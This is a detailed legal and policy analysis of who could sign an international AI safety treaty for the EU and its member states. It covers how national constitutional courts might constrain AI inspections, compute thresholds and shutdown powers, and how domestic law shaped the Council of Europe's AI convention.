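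| Switzerland | Both chambers by ordinary majority, then voters if 50,000 citizens request it | Directly if precise enough | A statute can go to voters with the treaty | Main risk is losing a referendum | A statute can go to voters with the treaty |
| China | A majority of all Standing Committee members, after a party decision | Unsettled, so probably through domestic rules | The State Council can regulate civilian developers, but the military needs separate orders | Few legal limits, but a high commercial cost | Must fit with secrecy and data laws |

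## Who can sign for the European Union and its member states

The Netherlands and the other 26 members of the European Union have given the Union part of their power to make treaties. Before any of them could join the sample agreement, they would have to work out which duties the Union may accept for all of them and which each country must accept for itself. This division would determine how many governments, parliaments and voters could block the agreement.

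### Exclusive, shared and national powers

The Union has only the powers, called "competences", that its member states have conferred on it by treaty. In a field of exclusive competence, such as trade policy, member states may act only with the Union's permission. In a field of shared competence, such as the internal market or the environment, both may legislate, but member states lose their power to the extent that the Union uses its own. Research is a partial exception, because the Union can run programmes without displacing national policy. National security remains the responsibility of each member state alone.

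This division can change without an amendment to the EU treaties, as a dispute about lorry drivers showed. In 1969 the European Community, the Union's predecessor, adopted a regulation on drivers' working hours. Its six members were also negotiating the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA) on the same subject with other countries. They decided to continue negotiating as individual states, and the European Commission, the Community's executive, sued.

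In its *ERTA* judgment of 1971, the Court of Justice held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may not make commitments to non-member countries that affect those rules, even if all of them act together. Otherwise they could use treaties to undo what they had agreed within the Community. The Commission still lost the case, because the talks in dispute had begun before the relevant regulation existed and the Court thought that changing negotiators so late might make them fail.

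Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Union has exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement if a Union law provides for it, if the Union needs the agreement to exercise an internal power, or if the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Article 216 uses similar grounds to determine whether the Union can join an agreement at all. It also makes the Union's agreements binding on every member state.

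The overlap with Union law does not have to be complete. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) cites a line of cases in which it was enough that Union law covered the area "to a large extent". But the common rules have to come from legislation. In Opinion 2/15 (2017), on a trade agreement with Singapore, the Court rejected the Commission's argument that the EU treaty articles on free movement of capital were themselves common rules.

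The Union's general power over the internal market would therefore not have been enough to exclude member states from an AI treaty. The AI Act, which the Union adopted in June 2024, changed the member states' position. It sets detailed rules for selling and using AI that apply directly in every member state, so any treaty on the same subject is likely to affect those rules.

### Who negotiates, votes and consents

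Under Article 218 TFEU, the Commission asks the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 governments vote, for permission to negotiate. The Council can give the Commission instructions. When the text is ready, the Council authorises signature and the European Parliament votes on whether to consent. The Council then concludes the agreement, which is the Union's equivalent of deciding to ratify. Parliament cannot amend the text, but its consent is necessary for most agreements in fields where it shares lawmaking power with the Council, including AI regulation.

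The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the Union's population. An abstention adds nothing to either total, so it has the same effect as a vote against. Under this rule, no single government can block an agreement.

Before the Union concludes an agreement, any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the Union cannot join unless the agreement or the treaties change. A ruling made after the Union has joined may not release it from the agreement. In 1991 the Commission concluded a competition agreement with the United States on its own authority. France sued, and in 1994 the Court annulled the Commission's act but noted that the agreement still bound the Community internationally. If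 the wrong institution signed an AI agreement, the Union could likewise remain bound by it after the Court annulled the signing.

### Mixed agreements and their vetoes

If part of an agreement falls outside the Union's competence, the member states must also join, making it a "mixed agreement". Governments sometimes insist on joining even when the Union could legally exercise a shared competence alone. Each member state then ratifies under its own constitution, so a state that would have been outvoted in the Council can block the agreement by refusing to ratify it.

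Wallonia, a Belgian region with about 3.6 million people, used such a veto in October 2016. Belgium's federal government could not sign the Union's trade agreement with Canada without the consent of its regions, and the Walloon parliament refused. After two weeks of talks, Wallonia accepted the agreement in return for several assurances, including that Belgium would ask the Court for its opinion on the planned investment tribunals. The Union and Canada signed three days later than planned.

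Most of the Canada agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but ten member states had still not ratified it by the end of 2024. The Cypriot parliament voted against it in 2020, but provisional application continued because the government never formally notified the Union that ratification had permanently failed.

Dutch voters delayed the Union's association agreement with Ukraine in a similar way. Every other member state had ratified it when the Netherlands held an advisory referendum in April 2016. Turnout was 32%, and 61% voted against, so about a fifth of eligible voters rejected the agreement. EU leaders then adopted a decision stating, among other things, that the agreement did not promise Ukraine EU membership or military protection. The Dutch parliament approved the agreement in 2017, and it entered into force that September.

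In both cases the objectors won clarifications and the agreement survived. People who see these vetoes as safeguards can point out that the Walloon parliament asked about the tribunals when most others had not, and that the Court then examined them. But a procedure that lets under 1% of the Union's population block an agreement for the rest is hard to defend, particularly if the agreement is urgent.

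Provisional application is faster than waiting for full ratification, but it would suit an AI agreement badly because the Union can provisionally apply only the parts within its own powers. It might apply a limit on commercial training at once, while inspectors' access to military sites waited for all 27 member states to ratify. Until then, a rival could not fully check whether Europe was complying.

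Two opinions of the Court offer better ways around the problem. In Opinion 2/15, the Court found that the Union had exclusive competence over nearly all of the Singapore agreement. The exceptions were investments that give the investor no real control of a company, such as small shareholdings, and the settlement of disputes between investors and states. The Union then split the agreement in two. It concluded the trade part on its own, and that part entered into force in November 2019. The investment part was left for every member state to ratify.

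Opinion 1/19 (2021) concerned the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, a Council of Europe treaty that several member states refused to ratify. The European Parliament asked whether the Council of the EU could wait until all member states agreed. The Court replied that the Council may wait for political reasons but is not obliged to, and that it may not turn a qualified-majority decision into one that requires unanimity. The Union joined the convention in June 2023, but only for matters within its exclusive competence. Six member states still had not ratified it at that time.

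### How the Union joined the AI convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member countries, including all 27 EU members. Its AI convention is the first test of who may sign an AI treaty for Europe. The EU joined without its member states, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists none of them as signatories.

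The Commission received its negotiating mandate on 21 November 2022 (Council of the EU, *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union*, 2025), almost 19 months before the Union adopted the AI Act. The Act was in force by the time ministers voted on signature in August 2024. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024), 24 governments voted in favour and three, which it does not name, abstained.

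The Commission and the Council also disagreed about who should arrange the signature. In a statement attached to the vote, the Commission cited an April 2024 judgment that gives it this task for agreements outside foreign and security policy, and objected to the Council setting rules for it. The Union signed on 5 September 2024.

In July 2025 all 27 governments voted to ask for the European Parliament's consent. Two of Parliament's committees recommended giving it by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The full Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports.

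Foreign ministers adopted the final decision on 21 April 2026 as one of dozens of items that needed no debate. It was number 32 in the Council of the EU's *List of 'A' items* (2026). The Union ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026), a little over 20 months after signing it.

### The claim of exclusive competence

In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the EU reasoned that the convention and the AI Act largely overlap in what they cover and whom they bind. Joining the convention may therefore affect common rules, which gives the Union exclusive competence under Article 3(2). The Council concluded that only the Union should become a party, and that it should carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other Union law.

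Portugal had already objected in August 2024. It argued that the convention concerns shared competences, especially in matters that the AI Act leaves out. Portugal also pointed out that the convention does not fully exclude national security, because states must still conduct their security activities consistently with international law and with respect for democratic institutions. In Portugal's view, the convention therefore touched on a subject that member states had never given to the Union.

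Italy made a related argument a year later, in a statement reproduced in the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy added that the AI Act needs national legislation before it can work fully. It nevertheless voted with the other governments to send the decision to Parliament.

The Council probably has the better argument about this convention. The Court requires a large overlap with Union law, not a perfect one, and the condition about security activities mostly refers to obligations that states already have. Union law also commonly requires national legislation, which does not usually return treaty-making power to member states. Portugal's argument would be much stronger against an agreement that limited military AI.

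The Council told the Commission not to discuss national security at the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body. This protects the member states' powers, but it keeps the Union from speaking on the subject when the member states, which are responsible for it, are not parties themselves. Each member state may send one representative, but only as part of the Union's delegation.

### The demand for 27 votes

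The Union risked losing influence by joining alone. If each party had one vote in the Conference of the Parties, the Union, with roughly 450 million people, would have the same voting power as San Marino. The Council therefore wants the Union to have 27 votes, one for each member state.

The other parties may not agree to give the Union 27 votes. By October 2026 the convention had 20 signatories besides the Union, so 27 votes would outnumber them all. Any party can hold up the Union's request, because the Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force.

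The Istanbul Convention offers little help as a precedent for the Union's voting rights. According to EU Monitor, a 2025 proposal for the convention's committee would keep a rule that gives the Union one vote in addition to those of the member states that are parties. Under that rule, the Union and its member states would have only one vote in total under the AI convention, because no member state has joined it. EU Monitor also reports that several non-EU countries wanted to settle the Union's voting rights in all Council of Europe conventions together, so the AI convention could become part of a larger dispute.

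France attached a condition to its support. If the Commission did not get 27 votes, France expected it to propose that member states join alongside the Union. If that did not happen either, France would consider that nobody was properly defending the Union's interests and would examine "all appropriate steps". Italy later repeated most of this.

The same fallback appears in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) and in the 2026 decision. It relies on Article 2(1) TFEU, which allows the Union to authorise member states to act where the Union has exclusive competence. In 2024 the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" and defended its right to decide what to propose. In the memorandum accompanying its 2025 proposal, it said it would propose the fallback if necessary.

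That promise matters because the Council cannot easily act without the Commission. In 2022 the Court struck down part of a Council decision that let member states join a treaty on regional product names alongside the Union. It did so because the Commission had not proposed the authorisation, not because authorising member states was unlawful in itself.

The fallback would also bring back the delays that the Union avoided by joining alone. Each member state would need whatever approval its own constitution requires, and some might refuse. The Union would at first be the convention's only party on the EU side, and 20 or more member states would join it a few years later. Other countries would then need to know whether to complain to the Union or to a particular member state about a breach.

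### The sample agreement

In its 2026 decision, the Council stated that the division of powers should be assessed separately for each future AI treaty, so the decision does not settle who could sign a more demanding agreement. For the sample agreement, the division would probably look like this.

| Duty | What the Union could accept | What would involve member states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report AI incidents | Reports on commercial models, since the AI Act already makes developers of the most capable ones report serious incidents to the Commission | Incidents in military and intelligence systems |
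| 2. License or ban large training runs | Limits on commercial developers | Training by or for armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| 3. Keep research and weights unpublished | Rules on exports and on models offered in the Union | Much of the policy on universities and public research |
| 4. Admit inspectors | Access to commercial data centres, if the Union legislates for it | Military sites, and police help when an owner refuses entry |
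| 5. Accept new thresholds | Changes to its own part, which the Council can authorise a negotiator to approve in advance | Changes to any military limits |

The Union's claim to duty 2 is strong for commercial models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra obligations on its developer. A treaty that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP would leave almost no new models for those rules to cover, so it would clearly alter their scope.

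The claim is weaker for a company that trains a model and never releases it, because the AI Act mostly exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. The Union could fill this gap with a new regulation before it signed. Opponents might then argue that a training ban serves security rather than the internal market. In 2000 the Court annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did little to help trade between member states. The Union's best reply would be that 27 different training limits would split the market for AI.

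Inspections are the most likely reason for a mixed agreement. Every member state is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Union is not. For nuclear inspections, the European Atomic Energy Community, a sister organisation of the Union with its own treaty, joined its members in signing stronger rules with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September 1998. The rules took effect in April 2004, after all 15 member states had completed their procedures. If AI kept improving at its present speed, an agreement that took more than five years before inspectors were admitted would be nearly useless.

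Military terms could also change how the Council votes. Decisions under the common foreign and security policy normally require unanimity, so one government could block an agreement whose main purpose fell under that policy. The Union's foreign policy chief would lead the negotiations instead of the Commission, and Parliament would have no vote on an agreement that concerned only this policy. The Union cannot pass legislation under the policy, so it would still need an ordinary regulation to bind developers.

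A few security clauses would not be enough to require unanimity. In a 2018 case about a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan, the Court looked at the agreement's main purpose and held that the Council should have voted by qualified majority. Negotiators could therefore keep qualified-majority voting by writing an agreement mainly about commercial AI. If they presented it as arms control to win over the United States or China, they would make a European veto more likely.

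The most practical solution is to split the sample agreement, as the Union did with the Singapore agreement. The Union could join a treaty limited to commercial training and incident reports, by qualified majority and with Parliament's consent. Because the Union's agreements bind all its members, the training limit would cover commercial developers in all 27 countries, even those whose governments voted against it. Member states would join a separate protocol on military systems and inspections at their own sites.

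National parliaments would lose their vote on the first treaty, which is a real loss when an agreement restricts research and opens private premises to foreigners. They could still question their own ministers before the Council voted, and the European Parliament could reject the text. The other parties would also take a risk, because some member states might never ratify the protocol. Those parties could reduce the risk by refusing to let the commercial limits take effect until the most important countries, such as France, which has AI developers and nuclear forces, had joined both the treaty and the protocol.

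## Court limits on giving powers to an international AI body

If a parliament approves a ban on AI training above 10^24 FLOP and also accepts duty 5, an international technical body can later replace that threshold with one that no member of parliament has seen. Many constitutions treat this as a transfer of power, which may require a larger majority, a referendum or a constitutional amendment. In several European countries, a court can stop ratification until the government meets the requirement.

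An AI body might hold any of four powers, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

1. to recommend safety measures;
2. to inspect data centres;
3. to change binding thresholds;
4. to order a company to shut down a training run.

Recommendations raise no constitutional problem, because a country can ignore them. The sample agreement includes inspections and new thresholds. It does not include a power to shut down training runs, but negotiators might add one if they expected some governments to act too slowly against a dangerous run.

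### Germany

Article 24 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by ordinary statute. But under Article 23, a transfer to the European Union that changes the Basic Law in substance needs the support of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Article 79(3) bars any majority from changing certain core principles, including democracy and human dignity.

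In its judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) claimed the power to check that European integration leaves this core, Germany's "constitutional identity", intact. It upheld the treaty but found that an accompanying German law gave parliament too little say. The treaty let EU governments change some of the Union's rules later without negotiating a new treaty, for example by replacing unanimity with majority voting. The court held that Germany's representative could agree to such a change only if parliament had first passed a law approving it, and that parliament's silence did not count as approval. Germany adopted new legislation and ratified the treaty on 25 September 2009, less than three months after the ruling.

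The judgment also requires parliament to define the powers it transfers clearly enough to remain responsible for them. Under that standard, parliament could probably let the body move the training threshold between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP on evidence that smaller runs had become dangerous, but probably could not let it take "any measure necessary for AI safety".

The size of the majority became a problem in a later case. The Unified Patent Court is a shared court for patent disputes, and its judgments are enforceable in every participating country. In March 2017 the Bundestag unanimously approved the agreement creating it, but only about 35 of the 630 members were present. A private individual filed a complaint on 31 March, according to Hilge and Klopschinski's *The German Law Ratifying the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*. The Federal Constitutional Court then asked the federal president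 not to sign the law, as Clifford Chance's *Federal Constitutional Court on UPC* (2020) describes.

Almost three years later, the court declared the law void by five votes to three. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020) explains that replacing German courts with an international one changes the Basic Law in substance. Article 23 applied even though the patent court is not an EU institution, because the agreement was closely tied to the EU's plans. The majority reasoned that a country cannot easily take back powers it has transferred, so citizens may insist on the correct procedure. The dissenting judges warned that parliament would now seek a two-thirds majority for almost any such transfer to avoid a lawsuit, which would make decisions by narrow majorities impossible.

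To fix the defect, the Bundestag voted on a new approval law in November 2020, and about 570 members supported it, well over two-thirds. Opponents filed further complaints, and the president could not sign the law until August 2021, after the constitutional court had refused to block it. The patent court opened in June 2023, more than six years after the first vote. Britain had ratified the agreement in 2018 but withdrew in 2020, before Germany had finished.

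A global AI agreement led by the United States and China would not be closely tied to the EU, so Article 24 and an ordinary majority should be enough. But if member states joined a separate inspections protocol linked to an EU treaty, opponents could plausibly argue that the protocol needed a two-thirds majority, which is 420 votes in the present Bundestag. The governing parties and the Greens together won 413 seats in the 2025 election, so they would need votes from the Left or the far-right AfD.

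Germany could perhaps give an international body even the power to order a shutdown. In 1984 the Constitutional Court let the government accept American nuclear missiles that only the US president could release. The court treated this as a transfer of power within NATO, which parliament had approved when Germany joined the alliance. But a shutdown order would apply to a private company, and the Basic Law guarantees the right to challenge public authority in court, so the company would need somewhere to challenge the order.

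### France

France's Constitutional Council can review a treaty before ratification if the president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber of parliament, or 60 members of either chamber ask it to. According to Les Cahiers du Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999*, a treaty requires a constitutional amendment if it contradicts the constitution, endangers constitutional rights, or undermines "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty".

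In *98-408 DC* (1999), the Conseil Constitutionnel applied this test to the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). It accepted the ICC's main purpose but found that parts of the statute conflicted with the French constitution. The statute removed the immunity of the president, ministers and members of parliament. It could also require France to hand over someone whom French law protected through an amnesty or a time limit on prosecution.

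The remaining conflict is directly relevant to AI inspections. The court's prosecutor could interview witnesses and examine public places in France without a French official present, even when the French justice system was working normally. The Council objected to this even though the prosecutor could not use force. It accepted requests that French authorities would carry out under French law, and it accepted that the prosecutor could act without France's cooperation if the French justice system was clearly unable to respond.

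An AI inspector would go much further than looking at a public place, because the job would involve entering private premises, counting chips and perhaps reading training code. The Council would very probably require a constitutional amendment if such inspectors could work alone, but France could probably ratify without one if French officials admitted and accompanied them. France already sends an escort with chemical weapons inspectors.

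The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues calls for continuous verification, so an official might have to be on site around the clock. Remote monitoring is harder to classify, because the Council has never considered a camera or network device that sends data directly to an international body. Sending the data to a French agency at the same time would be safer.

Thresholds could also raise a constitutional problem in France. In 1992 the Constitutional Council objected to a clause of the EU's Maastricht Treaty under which other governments could later outvote France on visa policy. A training limit that covered the French armed forces would be at least as sensitive, so a constitutional amendment seems likely unless France kept a veto. The argument for needing an amendment is weaker if the limit covers only commercial training.

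A one-sentence constitutional amendment of 8 July 1999 resolved all three conflicts with the International Criminal Court's statute by letting France recognise the court's jurisdiction as the treaty provides. France ratified the statute in June 2000. The amendment covers only that treaty, so an AI agreement would need its own. Both chambers of parliament would have to pass the same text, which would then need approval by referendum or by a three-fifths vote of the two chambers sitting together.

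### Ireland

Irish citizens can challenge a treaty before the government ratifies it, and two have won in the Supreme Court. In 1986 the twelve members of the European Community agreed to the Single European Act, which helped create the single market and committed them to consult one another on foreign policy. Raymond Crotty, an economist, argued that Ireland could not ratify the Act without changing the constitution.

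In *Judgment of the Supreme Court of Ireland, 'Crotty v. An Taoiseach'* (Finlay, 1987), three of the five judges held that the government could not give up its freedom to decide foreign policy. The Irish Times' *Haughey engaged in telephone diplomacy to ease fears on European referendum* recounts that the prime minister, Charles Haughey, had to ring other European leaders to explain. Voters approved a constitutional amendment on 26 May 1987, 47 days after the ruling. The Single European Act took effect in July, six months late for all twelve countries.

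The Irish Supreme Court has since made clear that a large commitment does not necessarily transfer power. In *Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others* (2012), a member of parliament challenged the treaty that created the euro area's rescue fund. The court let Ireland join because the treaty capped Ireland's contribution, so joining was itself a policy decision and did not give others the power to make Irish policy later. By the same reasoning, Ireland could promise, without a referendum, to keep training below a fixed limit. An open-ended promise to accept whatever limit the technical body chose would look more like the commitment in *Crotty*.

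In the most relevant case for AI, Patrick Costello, a Green member of parliament, challenged the EU's trade agreement with Canada, under which Canadian investors could claim damages from Ireland before special tribunals. The High Court saw no constitutional problem because the tribunals would operate only in international law, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*. But an Irish arbitration statute would have made their awards almost automatically enforceable in Irish courts. In November 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Ireland could not ratify the agreement while the statute had that effect.

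Six of the seven judges agreed that parliament could remedy the problem by letting the High Court refuse to enforce an award that seriously compromised Ireland's constitutional identity or its duty to uphold EU law (Gupta, 2025, *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025*). An order from an AI body would likewise have a fair chance of surviving a challenge if it took effect in Ireland only after an Irish judge had reviewed it on those grounds.

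One of the majority judges raised an objection that applies even more closely to duty 5. The trade agreement's joint committee of EU and Canadian representatives can issue interpretations that bind the tribunals. Hogan (2022), in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, considered these "a form of quasi-legislation" because the committee could change the agreement's meaning without a vote in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. Hogan did not object to the committee's power to propose formal amendments, since each party would approve those under its own procedures. A new training threshold would change an agreement's effect much more openly than an interpretation would.

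The court's decision did not rest on this point, and *Costello* is a weak precedent for other reasons too. All seven judges wrote separately, and Gupta quotes the constitutional scholar Oran Doyle as finding it "impossible to formulate any legal principle" for which the case can be cited. Irish government lawyers would still have to take Hogan's objection seriously, because anyone who sued over an AI agreement would raise it.

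Ireland took more than three and a half years to enact the necessary statute, which the president signed on 17 June 2026 (gov.ie's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026)). Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, then sued over the new law, and the government undertook to give a day's notice before ratifying the EU-Canada trade agreement (Western People's *Agreement reached on hearing over EU-Canada trade dispute* (2026)). The High Court began hearing the case in October (The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade* (2026)).

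### Denmark and Poland

In Denmark, an ordinary majority in parliament can approve a treaty that binds only the state. Section 20 of the constitution applies when a treaty lets an international body exercise state power directly over people or companies in Denmark. The approving law then needs the votes of five-sixths of all members (150 of 179). If it gets only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum, where it fails only if a majority votes no and those votes amount to at least 30% of the electorate.

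Denmark held a referendum on joining the Unified Patent Court in May 2014 because the government could not find the 150 votes in parliament that section 20 of the constitution required, and 62.5% voted in favour. Letting an international AI body send shutdown orders directly to Danish companies would require the same special procedure, but letting it set a new AI threshold that Danish regulators put into effect would not. Parliament would also have to define the body's powers, because Denmark's Supreme Court held in 1998 that the government cannot let an international organisation decide the extent of its own powers.

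Article 90 of Poland's constitution similarly requires two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or a referendum, for a law transferring state powers to an international organisation.

A 2021 Polish ruling is better known but harder to use as evidence. In a case brought by the prime minister, the Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the constitution to the extent that they let EU institutions act beyond the powers Poland had given them. Critics disputed the reasoning, and they also disputed the tribunal's legitimacy because parliament had elected some of its judges to seats that were already filled. In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the ruling violated EU law and that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court.

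The ruling is therefore little guide to how a properly appointed court would treat an AI agreement. But it shows that a government can seek a constitutional ruling against an obligation years after accepting it. Other parties to an AI agreement could still hold that government responsible under international law, but a training run might continue while they did so.

### The EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice protects the Union's legal system, and its own place at the top of it, much as national courts protect their constitutions. In Opinion 2/13 (2014) it rejected a draft agreement for the Union to join the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the EU treaties require the Union to join. One objection was that the human rights court in Strasbourg might decide how to divide responsibility for a violation between the Union and a member state. Another was that member states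 might take disputes about EU law to Strasbourg.

In Opinion 1/17 (2019), which Belgium had requested as part of the deal with Wallonia, the Court approved the investment tribunals in the Canada agreement because they could not give binding interpretations of EU law or strike down EU measures. They could only award damages, and they could not question the level of public protection that European lawmakers had chosen. Three and a half years later, Ireland's Supreme Court blocked the same tribunals. A favourable opinion from the EU court therefore doesn't guarantee that every member state can ratify.

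An AI body could usually count chips or propose a new threshold without interpreting EU law. It could have to interpret that law to settle a dispute over whether France or the Union had failed to enforce the limit, because it would be dividing responsibility between them. The agreement could avoid this by letting the Union and its member states decide which of them should answer a complaint.

A shutdown order would also need some form of judicial review. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the Court annulled an EU regulation that froze a Saudi businessman's assets, even though the UN Security Council had required the freeze, because he had not seen the evidence against him or had a proper chance to reply. If the EU stopped a training run on an international AI body's orders, the developer could make the same complaint.

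### Testing the powers against each rule

The table gives the likely requirements for each power other than recommending.

| | Inspect data centres | Change binding thresholds | Order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | An ordinary law | An ordinary law with a defined range, or two-thirds if closely tied to the EU | The same majority, and access to a court |
| France | French officials present, or an amendment | Probably an amendment if the limit covers the military and France has no veto | An amendment, unless French authorities make the decision |
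| Ireland | A statute that leaves Irish courts in control of entry | Doubtful unless the Dáil can approve each change | A referendum, unless an Irish court can refuse to enforce the order |
| Denmark | Section 20 if inspectors can force entry themselves | An ordinary majority if the limit binds only the state | Section 20 if the order binds companies directly |
| Poland | Article 90 if inspectors take over a state power | Possibly Article 90 | Article 90 if the order binds companies directly |
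| EU Court of Justice | Few difficulties | Acceptable if the body gives no binding rulings on EU law | Judicial review of the order |

### Whether the courts really block treaties

These courts rarely stop a treaty permanently. In most of the rulings, the court identified a defect, and the government then corrected it.

| Treaty | Ruling | Repair | Time from ruling to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single European Act | Ireland, April 1987 | Referendum | 47 days |
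| Lisbon Treaty | Germany, June 2009 | New law on parliament's role | Under three months |
| International Criminal Court statute | France, January 1999 | Constitutional amendment | Five and a half months |
| Unified Patent Court Agreement | Germany, February 2020 | New vote with two-thirds | 18 months |
| EU-Canada trade agreement | Ireland, November 2022 | New statute on enforcement | Three years and seven months |
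| Accession to the human rights convention | EU, December 2014 | None so far | Almost 12 years and still waiting |

The objection is correct about most of these treaties, but even a temporary block could ruin an AI agreement. The estimate behind duty 5 assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about fiftyfold during a delay as long as Ireland's, for example from 10^24 FLOP to about 2 × 10^22. By the time the agreement entered into force, its limit would no longer restrain much.

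The prospect of a court challenge also changes what negotiators write. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice rejected an earlier plan for a European patent court, partly because the new court would have stood outside the EU's legal system. Governments rewrote the plan to make the court apply EU law and to exclude countries outside the EU. That exclusion later made it easier for the German judges to object, because they cited it as evidence that the agreement was closely tied to the EU and so needed a two-thirds majority.

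The Irish Times' *A quarter of a century of voter power* notes that some commentators consider *Crotty* an unnecessary interference with elected representatives, while others celebrate it as a democratic safeguard. The patent case supports the second view, because only about one in eighteen members of the Bundestag turned up to vote on replacing German courts. If a technical body set a new AI threshold, the people affected could not vote that body out of office. But in an emergency, waiting for several parliaments to approve a lower threshold could be more dangerous than letting experts set it.

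### Repairs that negotiators could use

Inspections are the easiest to fix. The agreement could require national officials to accompany every team and make them responsible for securing the inspectors' entry. It could also set a deadline for the escort to arrive and treat a missing escort as a refusal of access, so that a government couldn't use its escort to cause delay.

Each parliament could approve a range for thresholds in advance, with a right to reject changes outside it. This could follow the World Health Organization's health regulations, whose amendments bind every member country that does not reject them within a fixed period. The United States rejected a set of amendments in July 2025. The German court may not accept silence as consent, so Germany could pass a law requiring its government to reject any change outside the range unless the Bundestag had approved it.

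A shutdown power would be legally safest if the international body sent its order to the government and a national authority then ordered the company to stop. The company could stop first and challenge the order in court within days. If the judge did not uphold the order, the country might be in breach of the agreement, so the agreement should provide for that case, for example with a second review based on new evidence.

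Where a country needs a larger majority or a constitutional amendment, its government should start early. A German government with enough votes could seek a two-thirds majority even if its lawyers thought an ordinary majority sufficient. France could ask its Constitutional Council for a ruling as soon as it signed. The Council took 29 days to rule on the International Criminal Court's statute, while the EU Court of Justice took almost 20 months to give Opinion 1/17. A French amendment should also expressly cover later changes to thresholds, or opponents could reopen the constitutional question each time a threshold changed.

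The right to reject thresholds has the greatest drawback, because a country with many data centres could refuse a lower limit and attract developers from countries that had accepted it. The agreement could discourage this by letting the other parties restrict chip sales to that country or return to the old limit. An emergency reduction could also apply to all parties for 30 days before the right to reject took effect, if parliaments had approved this when they ratified the agreement.

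## How domestic law shaped the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids most of these constitutional disputes because it gives no international body power over anyone. It sets general duties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without training limits, inspections or thresholds that a technical body could change. Many of its clauses make those duties easier for governments to accept at home.

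The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September. The convention requires that people be able to contest important decisions that public bodies make with AI, and to complain to an authority. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and have an independent body oversee compliance.

### What the negotiators wanted

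All 46 members of the Council of Europe negotiated the convention, along with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. China, India and Russia did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), but governments kept them out of the drafting group, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025).

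The hardest question was whether to cover private companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how the drafts changed. The first, from June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights.

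The talks stalled in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted each country to decide whether to include its companies, while the EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country exempted them.

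The United States and the European Commission more or less swapped positions on national security. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to negotiate on it, and the United States gave way.

### Legal limits and political choices

Hoxtell's interviews give a legal reason for the US position on companies. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so President Biden's administration could act only under existing statutes. It could instruct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, and it offered to accept binding duties only in those areas.

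This constraint applied only to joining without new legislation. A president can sign a treaty that needs a statute and then ask Congress to pass one, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Biden's negotiators also had a political motive, which was to avoid getting ahead of domestic policymaking.

The EU's position on security also had both legal and political causes. The Union could not accept security duties by itself. Its member states could have joined the convention alongside it and accepted those duties themselves, but they probably did not want to, since they had just insisted on excluding national security from the EU's AI Act.

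The evidence of a legal obstacle is weakest for Britain, whose Parliament can regulate companies as it likes. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* reports on leaked comments from September 2022 in which British officials, unlike several other delegations, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector. That looks like a policy preference, though the comments were only initial views. For Canada, Israel and Japan, the published record does not show whether law or policy explains their positions. Canada's provinces might have made a broad duty on companies difficult, for example, but there is no public evidence that its negotiators raised this.

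The public record of the negotiations is unlikely to improve soon. Stoyanova asked the Council of Europe for the preparatory documents, which include the positions of individual states, and learned in April 2025 that they are not public. The organisation has kept such papers confidential since the 1960s. Hoxtell's account relies on seven interviews, only one of them with a person described as a government participant and one with a Commission representative.

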